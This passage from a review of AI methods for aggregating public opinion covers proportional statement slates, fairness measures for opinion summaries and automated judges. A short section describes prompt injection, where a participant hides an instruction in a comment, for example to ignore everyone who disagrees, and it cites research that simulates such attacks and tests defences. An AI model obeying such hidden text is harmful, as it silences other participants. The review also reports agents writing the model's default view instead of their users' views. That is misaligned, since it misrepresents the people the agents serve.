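The original method needs someone to fix the number of statements in advance, and it doesn't limit their length. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number with a word budget for the whole slate. With 100 residents and 200 words, each resident's share is two words, so a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters and a 20-word statement needs ten. A small group can therefore get a place on the slate if its statement is short.

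PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine) starts at the highest rating and searches for a statement that enough people would rate that highly, with longer statements needing more supporters. If it finds one, it adds the statement to the slate and leaves its supporters out of later searches. When it finds no more, it lowers the required rating by one step and searches again.

This method's guarantee allows for errors, unlike the original method. Suppose every predicted rating is within one point of the true rating, and the model always finds a statement with at least 80% as many supporters as the best possible statement. A group that needed 20 members for a claim now needs 20/0.8 = 25. If all 25 would rate some statement 6, at least one of them gets a statement they rate 4 or higher. This two-point loss is twice the largest prediction error, and Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do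 better in the worst case.

The guarantee depends on the largest prediction error, not the average. In the abortion study, the average error was 0.93 points, but some predictions could still have been off by three points or more. A three-point error allows a loss of six points, so on PROSE's six-point scale the guarantee rules out no outcome.

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on three sets of 80 online drug reviews and on comments by 41 participants in a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Each slate had to fit within about 160 words. GPT-4o, using a different prompt from the one inside PROSE, rated from 1 to 6 how well each person's assigned statement matched what they had written. The table gives the mean rating and, in brackets, the share of 100 sampled alternative statements that revealed a violation of the proportional guarantee.

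| Dataset | PROSE | One statement per cluster | Single prompt with the opinions | Single prompt without the opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, balanced | 3.42 (19%) | 3.14 (30%) | 2.76 (65%) | 2.58 (68%) |
| Birth control, imbalanced | 3.87 (14%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.77 (41%) |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 (10%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.15 (19%) |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 (5%) | 2.79 (37%) | 3.06 (13%) | 2.54 (32%) |

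PROSE had the best mean score every time. It also beat a version that wrote five statements of any length, whose slates were two to three times as long. Of the 16 comparisons with other methods, 14 were statistically significant at the 5% level. If anything, the scoring understated PROSE's performance, because the researchers assigned people to the single-prompt slates using the final scores but kept PROSE's own assignments. They estimate that reassigning people would have raised PROSE's scores by about 15%.

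The absolute scores are less impressive. They range from 3.4 to 3.9, near the middle of the scale, and the judge found some violations in every PROSE slate. For the obesity drug, PROSE wasn't significantly better than a prompt that contained none of the patients' reviews. GPT-4o could apparently guess much of what patients would write, so a decent score for this drug is weak evidence that a slate reflects these particular patients.

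No person rated any of these slates, so this is a weaker test than the abortion study. GPT-4o's judgments with the judge's prompt also agreed only loosely with its judgments with the prompt inside PROSE. This makes it less likely that PROSE won only by optimizing for its own judge's ratings, but it also means that at least one of the two prompts must often produce wrong estimates of what people would think.

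### Fairness by lottery

Some decisions need a single text. Blair and Larson, whose word-by-word search for statements is described above, also make the choice of one text proportional by using a lottery. They set the probabilities so that no group could use its share of the probability to get a result that is better for some of its members and worse for none.

If the residents split 50–30–20 and each of three statements pleases only its own supporters, the lottery picks the statements with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If there is also a compromise that gives everyone 60% of the satisfaction they would get from their favourite, the lottery always picks the compromise. The guarantee applies to the lottery's probabilities rather than to the statement drawn, so in the first case the city would have a one in five chance of getting a statement for no change that 80% of residents reject.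 Blair and Larson confirmed the guarantee only in a simulation with 81 possible texts, and they have no such guarantee for their searches for a single statement.

They judge those searches by perplexity, and the results depend heavily on which model calculates it. In the main test described earlier, beam search scored 2.87 and a prompted version of the Habermas Machine scored 9.67 (lower is better). Llama 3.1 8B generated and scored the statements for both methods, so unfamiliar wording can't explain this gap. But beam search had an advantage because it optimised nearly the same number that the test measured.

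That advantage shrank when another model did the scoring. In one experiment, Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements and Llama scored them. Beam search scored 10.16 (lower is better) and the Habermas Machine 12.48, but writing five complete drafts and keeping the best scored 7.67. GPT-4.1 also ranked the statements from six methods on behalf of each group member. The best of 50 drafts had the best average rank for the worst-off member (3.33), while beam search came third (5.07), the Habermas Machine fifth (5.40) and lookahead search last (5.80). So the searches do not reliably produce fairer statements than writing several drafts and keeping the best.

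Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether a statement is useful. For the 41 people from Bowling Green, beam search scored 3.29, better than the prompted Habermas Machine's 14.08. Its statement calls for affordable housing, public transport, mental-health services, better roads and an inclusive community. Hardly anyone would object to this list, but it sets no priorities and doesn't mention any disagreement.

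### When AI agents take part for people

A slate or statement for thousands of people requires thousands of opinions, and few people have time to write an opinion on every issue. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, Habermolt, where each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for its user, rank the proposed group statements and add new ones. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement, as the Habermas Machine does. Users can correct anything their agent has done, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

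By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions from 140 discussions. Within a discussion, opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions by independent agents began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

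Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may differ from other users, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Low and colleagues suggest that agents may express the model's default view of a topic instead of what they know about their users. If so, some of the variety is lost before the opinions are combined, and even a perfectly proportional slate would represent only what the agents wrote.

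Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a single statement across ten discussions. Two language models judged whether agents would recognise the statement as their own and whether a policymaker could act on it. No method was best at both. This is further evidence that a single statement for a divided group tends to lose either support or substance, although the only judges were language models.

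Gudiño-Rosero is more optimistic about predicting individual preferences in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). He used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others better than a rule that assumed people always favour their own side's policies. So a model can learn things about a person's opinions that their political orientation doesn't reveal, at least when it can learn from that person's choices.

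The dissertation then turns to political parties, which often issue one statement for members who disagree. Gudiño-Rosero uses legislative records to build agents that each represent a Swiss lawmaker, and has agents from the same party write bridging statements, which are meant to connect the party's factions. He measures whether these statements cover more of the factions' viewpoints than the party's official communications do. Measuring coverage can show when a statement that claims to speak for a party omits one of its factions.

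Such a comparison gives the agents an advantage over a press office that writes for voters if the lawmakers' records supply both the agents' opinions and the list of viewpoints. Parties also sometimes leave out a faction's view deliberately because the faction lost a party vote on the matter. Finally, a statement might cover every faction's view without any faction being willing to sign it.

### Participants who try to steer the result

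A participant could try to manipulate a model that reads people's comments by hiding an instruction in one, such as to ignore everyone who disagrees. This is called prompt injection. Fish and colleagues and Boehmer and colleagues both say this risk should be addressed before anyone uses their methods for important decisions. Gudiño-Rosero simulates such attacks on consensus statements with data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. He studies how the success of the attacks depends on the balance of opinion and the style of argument, and tests defences that include detecting the attacks and training the model to resist them.

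A proportional guarantee also gives people a reason to open multiple accounts. If any 20 people are entitled to a statement, one person with 20 accounts can get one too, and the algorithm will treat those accounts as an unusually united group. An organiser therefore has to check who is taking part, which no language model can do from the comments alone.

People have more reason to cheat when the result is binding. Revel and Pénigaud also argue against binding uses, because they think a group has no single will that software could uncover. They conclude that these outputs should help people reflect on their options rather than make decisions for them.

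For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues propose a final check in which participants vote on the slate and on one another's own statements. The organiser would adopt the slate only if the votes showed no violation of the guarantee by any of the participants' statements. With 100 residents and five generated statements, each resident would have up to 105 statements to read, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. But the check doesn't rely on the model's predictions, and if the slate fails, the city can choose a proportional one from the residents' own statements.

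## What makes an opinion summary good, and who should judge it?

A good opinion summary reports what people said and how many said it, without inventing or dropping a view. The usual automatic score measures hardly any of this, and newer fairness metrics cover only part of it. People can check more, but what they notice depends on whether they wrote the comments, have read them, or have seen only the summary.

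### Counting shared words

Much of the research on opinion summaries deals with product reviews, where the aim is usually to convey the majority's opinion (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2024, *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*). Someone buying a chair loses little if the summary leaves out the one customer who disliked the colour, but a city council reading a summary of public comments can't ignore the opponents so easily.

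The standard score comes from *ROUGE* (2004), which introduced several ways to count the words and word sequences that a summary shares with reference summaries written by people. The simplest version counts single words. A common form of the score is

2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference).

Suppose the reference is "Most residents support car-free streets, but shopkeepers oppose them because customers need parking." One model writes, "Most residents support car-free streets because customers need parking." All nine of its words appear in the 13-word reference, so it scores 18/22, or 0.82, even though it omits the shopkeepers' opposition and attributes their reason to the residents. Another model writes, "The majority favours closing roads to traffic, while local businesses object that visitors have to drive." Its meaning is close to the reference's, but they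 share no words, so it scores 0.

Tay, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Red-faced ROUGE*, point out that ROUGE treats all words in the reference equally, although some matter much more than others in an opinion summary. Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Evaluation of Review Summaries via Question-Answering*, propose turning the opinions in the reference into questions and answers instead of counting words. This should handle paraphrases better, but there will be no questions about opinions the reference omits.

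Reference summaries omit some opinions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, call a summary unfair if any group of reviewers gets less than 80% of the share it had in the reviews. When they estimated each group's share by matching words, 95% of the human-written references for Amazon products were unfair, compared with 68% of GPT-3.5's summaries. When they used one of their language-model methods instead, 92% of the references and 93% of GPT-3.5's summaries were unfair. It is therefore unclear whether people did worse than the model, but most references were unfair by both methods, so a summary can earn a high ROUGE score by resembling an unfair reference.

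### What readers consider fair

*Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ROUGE scores match readers' sense of fairness. The study used 50 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election and 50 about the MeToo movement. An algorithm made 21 summaries with different degrees of bias, each consisting of 15 tweets. Six readers, who didn't know who had written the tweets, then rated how fairly each summary represented the full set.

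A summary with twelve pro-Republican tweets, three neutral ones and no pro-Democratic ones got almost the same ROUGE score as one with six from each side and three neutral. In the three batches of summaries, ROUGE scores correlated at 0.51, 0.61 and 0.64 with the share of readers who called a summary "very fair". These correlations are imprecise because each batch had only six to eight summaries. With seven summaries, the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

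The readers could usually tell a tweet's political side from its text, and they judged the election summaries partly by the balance between the sides. For the MeToo summaries, the researchers varied the balance between male and female authors. The readers couldn't see this balance, and their ratings were unrelated to it. They judged these summaries mainly by which opinions were present, so a summary that quotes men and women equally can still seem unfair if it leaves out an opinion.

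Shandilya and colleagues' alternative to ROUGE measures how evenly a summary represents the opinions in the tweets. The readers listed the distinct opinions before they saw any summaries, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 1 (completely) to −1 (not at all). The measure averages the scores for each opinion and calculates the Gini coefficient of the averages, a statistic that economists use for income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if every opinion gets the same exposure and rises as a few opinions get most of it. Its correlation with the share of readers who called a summary "very unfair" was 0.84, 0.74 and 0.94.

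Some of this match may only show that the readers were consistent, since the same six people gave both sets of ratings. The Gini coefficient also divides by the average score, which fails when positive and negative scores cancel out, so the scale should be shifted before the measure is reused. A summary that left out every opinion would also count as perfectly equal.

### Criteria that conflict

Suppose a city asks residents about closing its market square to cars and receives 100 comments. Of the commenters, 70 support the closure, 20 support it only if deliveries are exempt, and 10 oppose it. Someone judging a summary of these comments could ask any of the following questions.

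| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Did people really say this? |
| Informativeness | Does a reader learn specific points and reasons? |
| Neutrality | Does the wording avoid favouring a side? |
| Representativeness | How well does the summary capture this person's opinion? |
| Agreement | Does this person endorse the text? |
| Usefulness for decisions | Does the summary help the people who have to decide? |

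The summary "Residents hold a range of views on the square" is faithful and neutral but gives the council no useful information. Adding detail makes a summary more informative but also makes errors more likely. One resident's comment that fire engines need a four-metre passage may be the most useful, but it comes from one person in a hundred, and including it leaves less room for other people's reasons.

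Neutral wording can make a summary less faithful. If an opponent writes that the council rigged its traffic survey, a summary that says "Some residents question the survey" is calmer but turns an accusation into a doubt. Usefulness can also conflict with faithfulness. The council would like to know which exemptions might win over the ten opponents, but if none of them mentioned exemptions, any answer in the summary would be a guess.

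Agreement is the criterion most likely to mislead, because a dissenting rater may find their own view perfectly represented in a summary and still disagree with most of it. Raters therefore need separate questions about quality and agreement, as in DeepMind's 2022 study.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarise sets of news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. They measured how neutral the sentences were, how evenly and how proportionally the summaries represented the three political positions, how many of the people, places and organisations in the articles the summaries mentioned, and whether they preserved the articles' attitudes towards them. They found conflicts between these measures. No model family did well on all five, and prompts that asked for fairer summaries improved some scores but led all three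 families to mention fewer of the people, places and organisations.

It makes little sense to give up faithfulness for any other criterion, because an invented opinion misleads every reader, however neutral or useful the rest of the summary may be. How to rank the other criteria depends on what the summary is for.

### Proportional or equal space?

People who agree that a summary should include every view may still disagree about how much space each should get. Proportional representation gives each view the same share of the summary as it had in the comments, while equal representation gives all views equal space. Shandilya and colleagues link equal representation to the moral principle of redressing undeserved inequalities.

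Suppose summary A gives 90% of its space to supporters of closing the square, 10% to those who want exemptions, and none to opponents, while summary B gives each view a third. The table shows each summary's total variation distance from the two ideals.

| | Distance from proportional (70–20–10) | Distance from equal |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Summary B | 0.37 | 0 |

A is closer to proportional, although it leaves out the opponents. B includes everyone's reasons, but a reader could easily think that a third of the residents oppose the closure.

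Both ideals have practical problems. In a 100-word summary, proportional representation leaves ten words for the opponents, just enough for "Ten residents oppose closure because shops depend on passing trade." A 50-word summary would have no room for the reason. Equal representation, like coverage, depends on how the evaluator counts the views. If the evaluator splits the opponents into two views because they give two reasons, their total share rises from a third to a half.

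A summary can avoid much of this dilemma by stating the numbers. If it states that 70 residents support the closure, 20 want exemptions and 10 are opposed, it does not need to show the level of support through the space each view gets, and can give each view as many words as its reasons require. Measures based only on space would rate such a summary as disproportionate.

### How the fairness measures work

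Zhang and colleagues estimate each group's share of a summary either by checking whose comments contain each word or by using language models to compare the summary with each group's comments. They then calculate four measures of proportional fairness, which the table applies to A and B.

| Measure | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Does any view get less than 80% of its proportional share? | yes | yes |
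| Average shortfall per view | 0.067 | 0.122 |
| Proportion of thresholds between 0 and 100% that the summary fails | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Unevenness of the shortfalls | 0.044 | 0.163 |

To pass the 80% test, a summary must give the three views at least 56%, 16% and 8% of its space. Summary A gives too little to exemptions and opposition, while B gives too little to support. The binary unfair rate is the share of a model's summaries that fail this test. The average shortfall, which the paper calls the unfair error rate, counts only views that get less than their share. It equals the total variation distance divided by the number of views.

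The third measure uses every possible threshold instead of only 80%. B passes any threshold up to 48% because it gives supporters 33% of the space instead of 70%. A fails every threshold above zero because it omits a view. So B does better than A on this measure, although A does better on the average shortfall. Zhang and colleagues suggest a threshold of zero when each view only has to appear, but A would also pass under their formula at exactly zero, because the omitted view's share of zero isn't below the threshold.

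The fourth measure, second-order fairness, is the average distance of the shortfalls from their mean. It shows whether some views lose much more than others, but not which ones. Huang, Fayek and Zhang's 2024 measure does show the direction of a political bias:

((T_L − T_R) − (S_L − S_R)) / 2.

T_L and T_R are the shares of left- and right-leaning tweets in the input, and S_L and S_R are the shares of left- and right-leaning sentences in the summary, according to a classifier. If 70% of the tweets lean left and 30% lean right, an evenly split summary scores (0.4 − 0)/2 = 0.2. A positive score means the summary overrepresents the right, and a negative score means it overrepresents the left. With only two sides, the formula reduces to the left's share of the tweets minus its share of the summary. Averaging scores can hide bias, because a model that leans 0.3 to the left in half of its summaries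 and 0.3 to the right in the other half would average zero.

Huang and colleagues tested nine older models before any training on the task. A model that always split its summaries evenly would score −0.25 when 75% of the tweets leaned right and +0.25 when 75% leaned left. The nine models scored between −0.35 and −0.20 in the first case and between −0.04 and +0.12 in the second. The first range includes the even-split score, but the second is entirely below it, which suggests that the models favoured the left. In general, training them to summarise tweets increased the bias.

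### Model size and prompts

A larger model isn't reliably fairer. Huang and colleagues (2024) found no clear relationship between size and fairness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the larger Llama 2 models were generally fairer than the smallest, but GPT-4 wasn't clearly better than GPT-3.5, and about three quarters of its summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair. In the 2026 news study, medium-sized models such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 8B had the best overall balance within their families, ahead of versions with up to 72 billion parameters.

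The news study may not apply to public comments, because it labelled articles by their publisher's politics and summarised reporting as well as opinion. Its test of proportionality also treats a classifier's confidence as a measure of content. If the classifier gives a 60% probability that a summary leans left, the test counts 60% of the summary as left-leaning, but the classifier could give the same probability for a text with no political content.

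Prompts can make summaries somewhat fairer. When Zhang and colleagues added a definition of fairness to the prompt, the share of unfair summaries of tweets about Claritin, an allergy drug, fell from 51% to 47%. But the unevenness between tweets by men and women rose from 0.17 to 0.98, so the remaining shortfalls affected one gender more.

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, borrow a finding from psychology, that people reason better about "30 out of 100" than about abstract probabilities. Their prompts ask the model to count the positive and negative reviews and then write a summary that reflects the counts. The request to count had mixed effects by itself but helped more often in combination with an instruction to be fair or to think step by step. With step-by-step counting, the share of GPT-4o mini's review summaries that were unfair fell from 55% to 51%. (The caption of the results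 table labels decreases as regressions, but lower values are fairer.)

Larger models benefited more from these prompts. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model didn't count when prompted to, while the 70-billion-parameter version did. This is compatible with the news study's finding that the largest models weren't the fairest, because that study used an ordinary prompt. The fairest summaries in *REFER* came from prompts that supplied the true counts, so an organiser who has already counted the comments should include the numbers in the prompt.

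The results for political tweets are harder to interpret. The test used equal numbers of inputs with the two sides split 50–50, 75–25 and 25–75. If every summary were measured as evenly split, all the balanced inputs would pass the 80% test and all the others would fail, giving an unfair rate of 66.7% and an average shortfall of 8.3 percentage points. With an ordinary prompt, the five models had unfair rates of 66.4% to 66.7% and shortfalls of 8.6 to 8.8 points. Either the models gave both sides equal space whatever the input, or the matching method was barely sensitive to what the summaries contained. Researchers could find out which by running the measure on summaries written to favour one side.

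The newest commercial model in these studies is GPT-4o, from 2024, so they don't show how fair the leading models of 2026 are.

### Is similarity a sign of a good text?

Embedding similarity handles paraphrases better than ROUGE and needs no reference summary. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025), in *From Divergence to Consensus*, used it to compare three chatbots as mediators. Thirty students at the Hellenic Open University held 75 two-person discussions in Greek on sustainability questions, such as whether patients with healthy lifestyles should get priority in healthcare. The chatbot wrote a proposal based on both opinions. If the students rejected it, the chatbot asked why and tried again, for example by suggesting a compromise or reframing the question.

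The average cosine similarity between a student's initial opinion and the accepted proposal was 0.70 for ChatGPT 4.0, 0.61 for AI21's Jamba-Instruct and 0.58 for Mistral Large 2. The study treats ChatGPT's higher average as a sign of better mediation. But the students accepted all of these proposals, including those with lower similarity. A proposal may also be less similar because it contains a new idea that both students liked.

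The score also depends on how much the students agreed at the start. If two opinions have a similarity of s, no text can have an average similarity to them above √((1 + s)/2). This limit is 0.97 for s = 0.9 but 0.84 for s = 0.4. The students arranged their own sessions and chose the questions, and the averages don't adjust for differences between the pairs.

The number of similarity scores may be more informative than the scores themselves. The 75 discussions, 25 per model, should have produced 150 scores, one for each participant, but the study reports 124: 50 for ChatGPT, 40 for Mistral and 34 for Jamba. Five of Mistral's discussions and eight of Jamba's therefore seem to be missing. If these ended without an accepted proposal, the success rates would be 100% for ChatGPT, 80% for Mistral and 68% for Jamba, which would be better evidence for ChatGPT than the similarity scores. Triantafyllopoulos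 and Kalles acknowledge that cosine similarity may miss qualitative aspects of agreement.

A summary's average similarity to the comments hardly falls when the summary omits views. Suppose the three views on the market square have a similarity of zero to one another, and a summary's embedding is the average of the views it contains, weighted by the space it gives each one. A proportional summary would have an average similarity of 0.73 to the 100 comments, and a summary that mentioned only the 70 supporters would have 0.70. Real comments about the same square have more in common, so the difference would probably be even smaller.

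### Who should judge?

The people who wrote the comments are the best judges of whether a summary represents their own views. Only the shopkeeper who wrote about passing trade knows whether "concerns about local business" captures what she meant. But she probably hasn't read the other 99 comments, so she can't tell whether the summary gives each view the right weight or credits other people with things they never wrote. She may also prefer a summary that gives her side too much space.

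When people rate a summary of their own opinions, the average rating can hide an omission. Suppose all 100 residents would give a complete summary 5 out of 5. If a new version leaves out the views of the ten opponents, and they give it a 1 while everyone else still gives it a 5, the average is still 4.6. Organisers should therefore report ratings separately for the people who hold each view.

Other members of the public can judge whether a summary is clear and whether its wording seems slanted, but if they see only the summary, they cannot tell that the opponents are missing. Shandilya and colleagues' readers could judge omissions because they had read all 50 tweets, but few volunteers would read 5,000. A new group can also rate how well a text captures their own opinions, as in the abortion test by Fish and colleagues. This tests whether the text fits a wider population, but not whether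 it is faithful to the original comments.

Outside experts can do more thorough checks. A trained analyst can trace each claim to a comment and count how many people made it. A traffic engineer would see why the four-metre passage matters, and the officials who have to decide can say whether the summary helps them. But none of them can tell whether the shopkeeper feels represented. A specialist may also want to leave out a common concern because it is mistaken, even though it belongs in a report of what people said. Expert checks also take time. Shandilya and colleagues cite an estimate that evaluating the summaries for the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarisation contests, required 3,000 hours of human work.

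The instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues used a software tool to break summaries of the Claritin tweets into single claims, then had annotators check the claims and count each group's share. By this count, 59% of the summaries by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, were unfair, compared with 82% of GPT-3.5's. But when the annotators rated each summary's fairness overall, they judged 52% of text-davinci-003's summaries unfair and only 45% of GPT-3.5's. Counting gives every claim equal weight, whereas annotators rating a summary overall can put more weight on the claims they consider important.

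It therefore makes sense to ask each group only what it can answer. Residents can rate how well the summary captures their own comments. Analysts can list the views in the comments before reading the summary, then check it for omissions, made-up claims and wrong numbers. The council can judge whether the summary is useful. Even this is expensive for a consultation with thousands of comments, which is the main reason to use automated judges.

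## Can automated judges be trusted, and do summaries leave out minority views?

Automated judges can help rank summary-writing models, but they are much less reliable at judging whether a summary represents a particular person. This matters because the main evidence that summaries represent minority views less well comes from an automated judge. The measured gap is consistent in direction and mostly small, and some of it may come from the judge's errors.

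### Why people can't check everything

Measuring how well a summary represents a group requires comparing it with every member's opinion. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested 18 models on ten questions. For each question, each model wrote three summaries of each of eleven sets of 10 to 300 opinions. Comparing every summary with every opinion in its set takes almost 700,000 judgments, or more than 11,000 hours of human work at a minute each.

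People may struggle with the task too when there are many texts to read. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, doubts that anyone can remember a large number of product reviews and give each opinion its proper weight. He scored summaries by how widely the reviews supported their statements. Human-written summaries scored only slightly higher than sentences picked at random from the reviews, and an algorithm that chose sentences to maximise this score scored twice as high as the human-written summaries.

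### Judging summaries of reviews

Early tests of automatic scores used product and business reviews. Shen and Wan (2023), in *OpinSummEval*, had two people rate summaries by 14 systems and compared the ratings with 26 automatic measures. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. When they ranked the systems by average score, ROUGE's correlation with the human ratings was between −0.29 and 0.11. People rated GPT-3.5 best on all four criteria, but it came 12th of 14 on the simplest version of ROUGE.

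The best measure for most criteria was BARTScore, which uses a language model to calculate how probable a summary is given the reviews. Its correlations were 0.46 to 0.77 for ranking systems but only 0.22 to 0.34 for ranking individual summaries of the same reviews. No measure exceeded 0.42 on individual summaries. Averaging over 100 summaries cancels out many random errors, so a measure can be useful for choosing a system even if it is unreliable for judging a single summary. But averaging doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction, such as consistently low scores for unusual opinions.

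Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, got much better results by asking a language model to explain its assessment before giving a score. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.70 over seven criteria, while ROUGE's correlations were all negative. The task was fairly easy, though, because the target was the average rating of three people who worked on opinion summarisation, and the summaries ranged from very poor to nearly perfect. Each summary covered only eight reviews, which Siledar and colleagues call a major limitation.

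Their "relevance" criterion also works against minority views, because to score well a summary had to leave out opinions that were neither widely shared nor important. GPT-4 did worse on relevance than on any other criterion because it tended to include every detail. A judge that agrees with these raters might therefore penalise a summary of the market-square comments for mentioning the ten opponents.

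### DeliberationBank

Public consultations involve many more comments, and each participant may judge the summary differently. In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues released DeliberationBank, a dataset built for this case. They asked 3,000 people in the US for opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of sets of these opinions.

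Another 4,500 people, six per summary, each wrote their own opinion on the question and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and policy approval (whether they would approve of policymakers using it). Each person also compared the summary with another one on the same question.

General-purpose models also rated the same opinions and summaries, but their correlations with the human ratings stayed below 0.4. Larger models generally did better than small ones. Given five rated examples, GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.42 on representativeness but only 0.12 on informativeness.

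The researchers therefore trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge, which is based on DeBERTa, a small model related to BERT. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts that person's four ratings. After training on 80% of the annotations, its predictions for the other 20% had an overall correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second, at about 0.20. When given three examples, Claude averaged 0.30 across the four criteria, compared with 0.47 for DeliberationJudge.

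The trained judge also takes only about 0.03 seconds per judgment, so it could make all 700,000 in under six hours. Most general-purpose models took eight seconds or more, so they would need over two months to make the same judgments one at a time.

This judge gave the 18 summarising models similar scores. Averaged over the four criteria, they ranged from 0.55 for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny open model, to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores run from 0 to 1 but represent ratings from −1 to 7, because the researchers widened the five-point scale to fit the comparisons between summaries. Multiplying a score by 8 and subtracting 1 gives the rating, so the models averaged between 3.4 and 4.0 on the original scale. The differences among the leading models are tiny, and the published margins of error reflect variation between repeated summaries, not the judge's mistakes.

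### How reliable is the trained judge?

A correlation of 0.47 means the predictions account for about 22% of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the rest may be noise in the ratings. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so nobody knows how consistent the ratings are. If people rated the same summaries twice and their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.6, even a perfect judge's correlation with either set would be only √0.6, or about 0.77. Noise may therefore make all the judges look somewhat worse than they are.

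The way the data was split also makes the trained judge look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned individual annotations, rather than whole summaries, to the training and test sets. Since each summary had six raters, almost every summary in the test set was also in the training set with other people's ratings. The judge could therefore do fairly well by learning which summaries people liked, without learning how a particular opinion relates to a particular summary.

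The judge did much worse on new topics. The researchers collected opinions and ratings on two further questions, about banning phones in schools and about flexible work. The rank correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. With 200 raters, a correlation of 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, also lost most of its accuracy on the new questions. A city that wanted to use such a judge on its own consultation would first have to collect ratings from its residents.

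The choice of base model also made a surprising difference. The larger version of DeBERTa, trained on the same data, had an average correlation of only 0.17. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the smaller version balances capacity and generalisation better. Even so, such a big difference between closely related models is a reason to repeat the training before relying on the result.

They also checked whether the judge ranks summarising models as people do. The rank correlation was 0.70 for the overall score, 1.00 for informativeness and 0.60 for representativeness. With only five models, a judge that ordered them at random would reach 0.60 or more about one time in six. The evidence is therefore weakest for representativeness, the criterion that matters most for minority views.

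The raters hadn't written the original opinions and weren't asked to read them, so their ratings can't measure how faithful the summaries are. A summary with made-up opinions could score well on all four criteria.

For a single consultation, the judge might be most useful for finding comments that a summary has neglected. Suppose a council uses it to flag the 10% of comments with the lowest predicted representativeness. If predicted and real ratings follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.47, the flagged comments would include about 31% of the 10% with the lowest real ratings. With a correlation of 0.20, the figure for new topics, they would include about 17%, compared with 10% for a random selection. The automated version of OvertonBench was similarly weak at predicting individual ratings, doing only slightly better than each person's own average.

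### Two definitions of a minority opinion

One of the two ways Zhu and colleagues identified minority opinions was to ask participants. For this test, they collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who said yes counted as the minority, and those who said no or weren't sure counted as the rest.

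The other test covered all ten original questions. It turned the opinions into embeddings and used software to pick out those unlike the rest. This defines a minority view by what people wrote, not by what they believed about everyone else.

The people whose comments the software flags as unusual may overlap very little with those who call themselves a minority. A resident who opposes closing the market square might assume that most people agree with her because all the shopkeepers she knows do, so she wouldn't call herself a minority even though the software could flag her comment. A supporter whose neighbours all drive might wrongly believe that he is almost alone, although 69 other people wrote much the same thing. On a divisive topic such as tariffs, people on both sides may feel outnumbered, so the self-reported minority needn't share a position.

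Both definitions also differ from the usual political meaning of a minority, the smaller side in a dispute. If 30% of people give the same reason for opposing a policy, their comments may be too alike for the software to flag any of them. Neither definition identifies the people with the most at stake, such as disabled drivers in the car-free streets example.

### How large is the gap?

According to the trained judge, every model Zhu and colleagues tested represented the self-reported minority less well than the rest. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on the open question about AI. For statistically unusual opinions, the gap averaged 0.036 over all ten questions and ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across models.

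The table converts these gaps to the five-point scale. The last column shows what share of the group would have to give a 1 instead of a 5 to produce the whole gap if everyone else's ratings stayed the same.

| Comparison | Gap in score | Gap in rating points | Share falling from 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported minority, tariffs (largest gap) | 0.08 | 0.64 | 16% |
| Self-reported minority, AI | 0.02 | 0.16 | 4% |
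| Unusual opinions, ten questions | 0.036 | 0.29 | 7% |
| Random group, ten questions | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The largest gap is about as wide as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. The other gaps are small, but an average doesn't show who is affected. A gap of 0.64 points could mean that most of the minority found their view expressed slightly less well, which would hardly matter to a council, or that the summary completely ignored the views of one in six of them.

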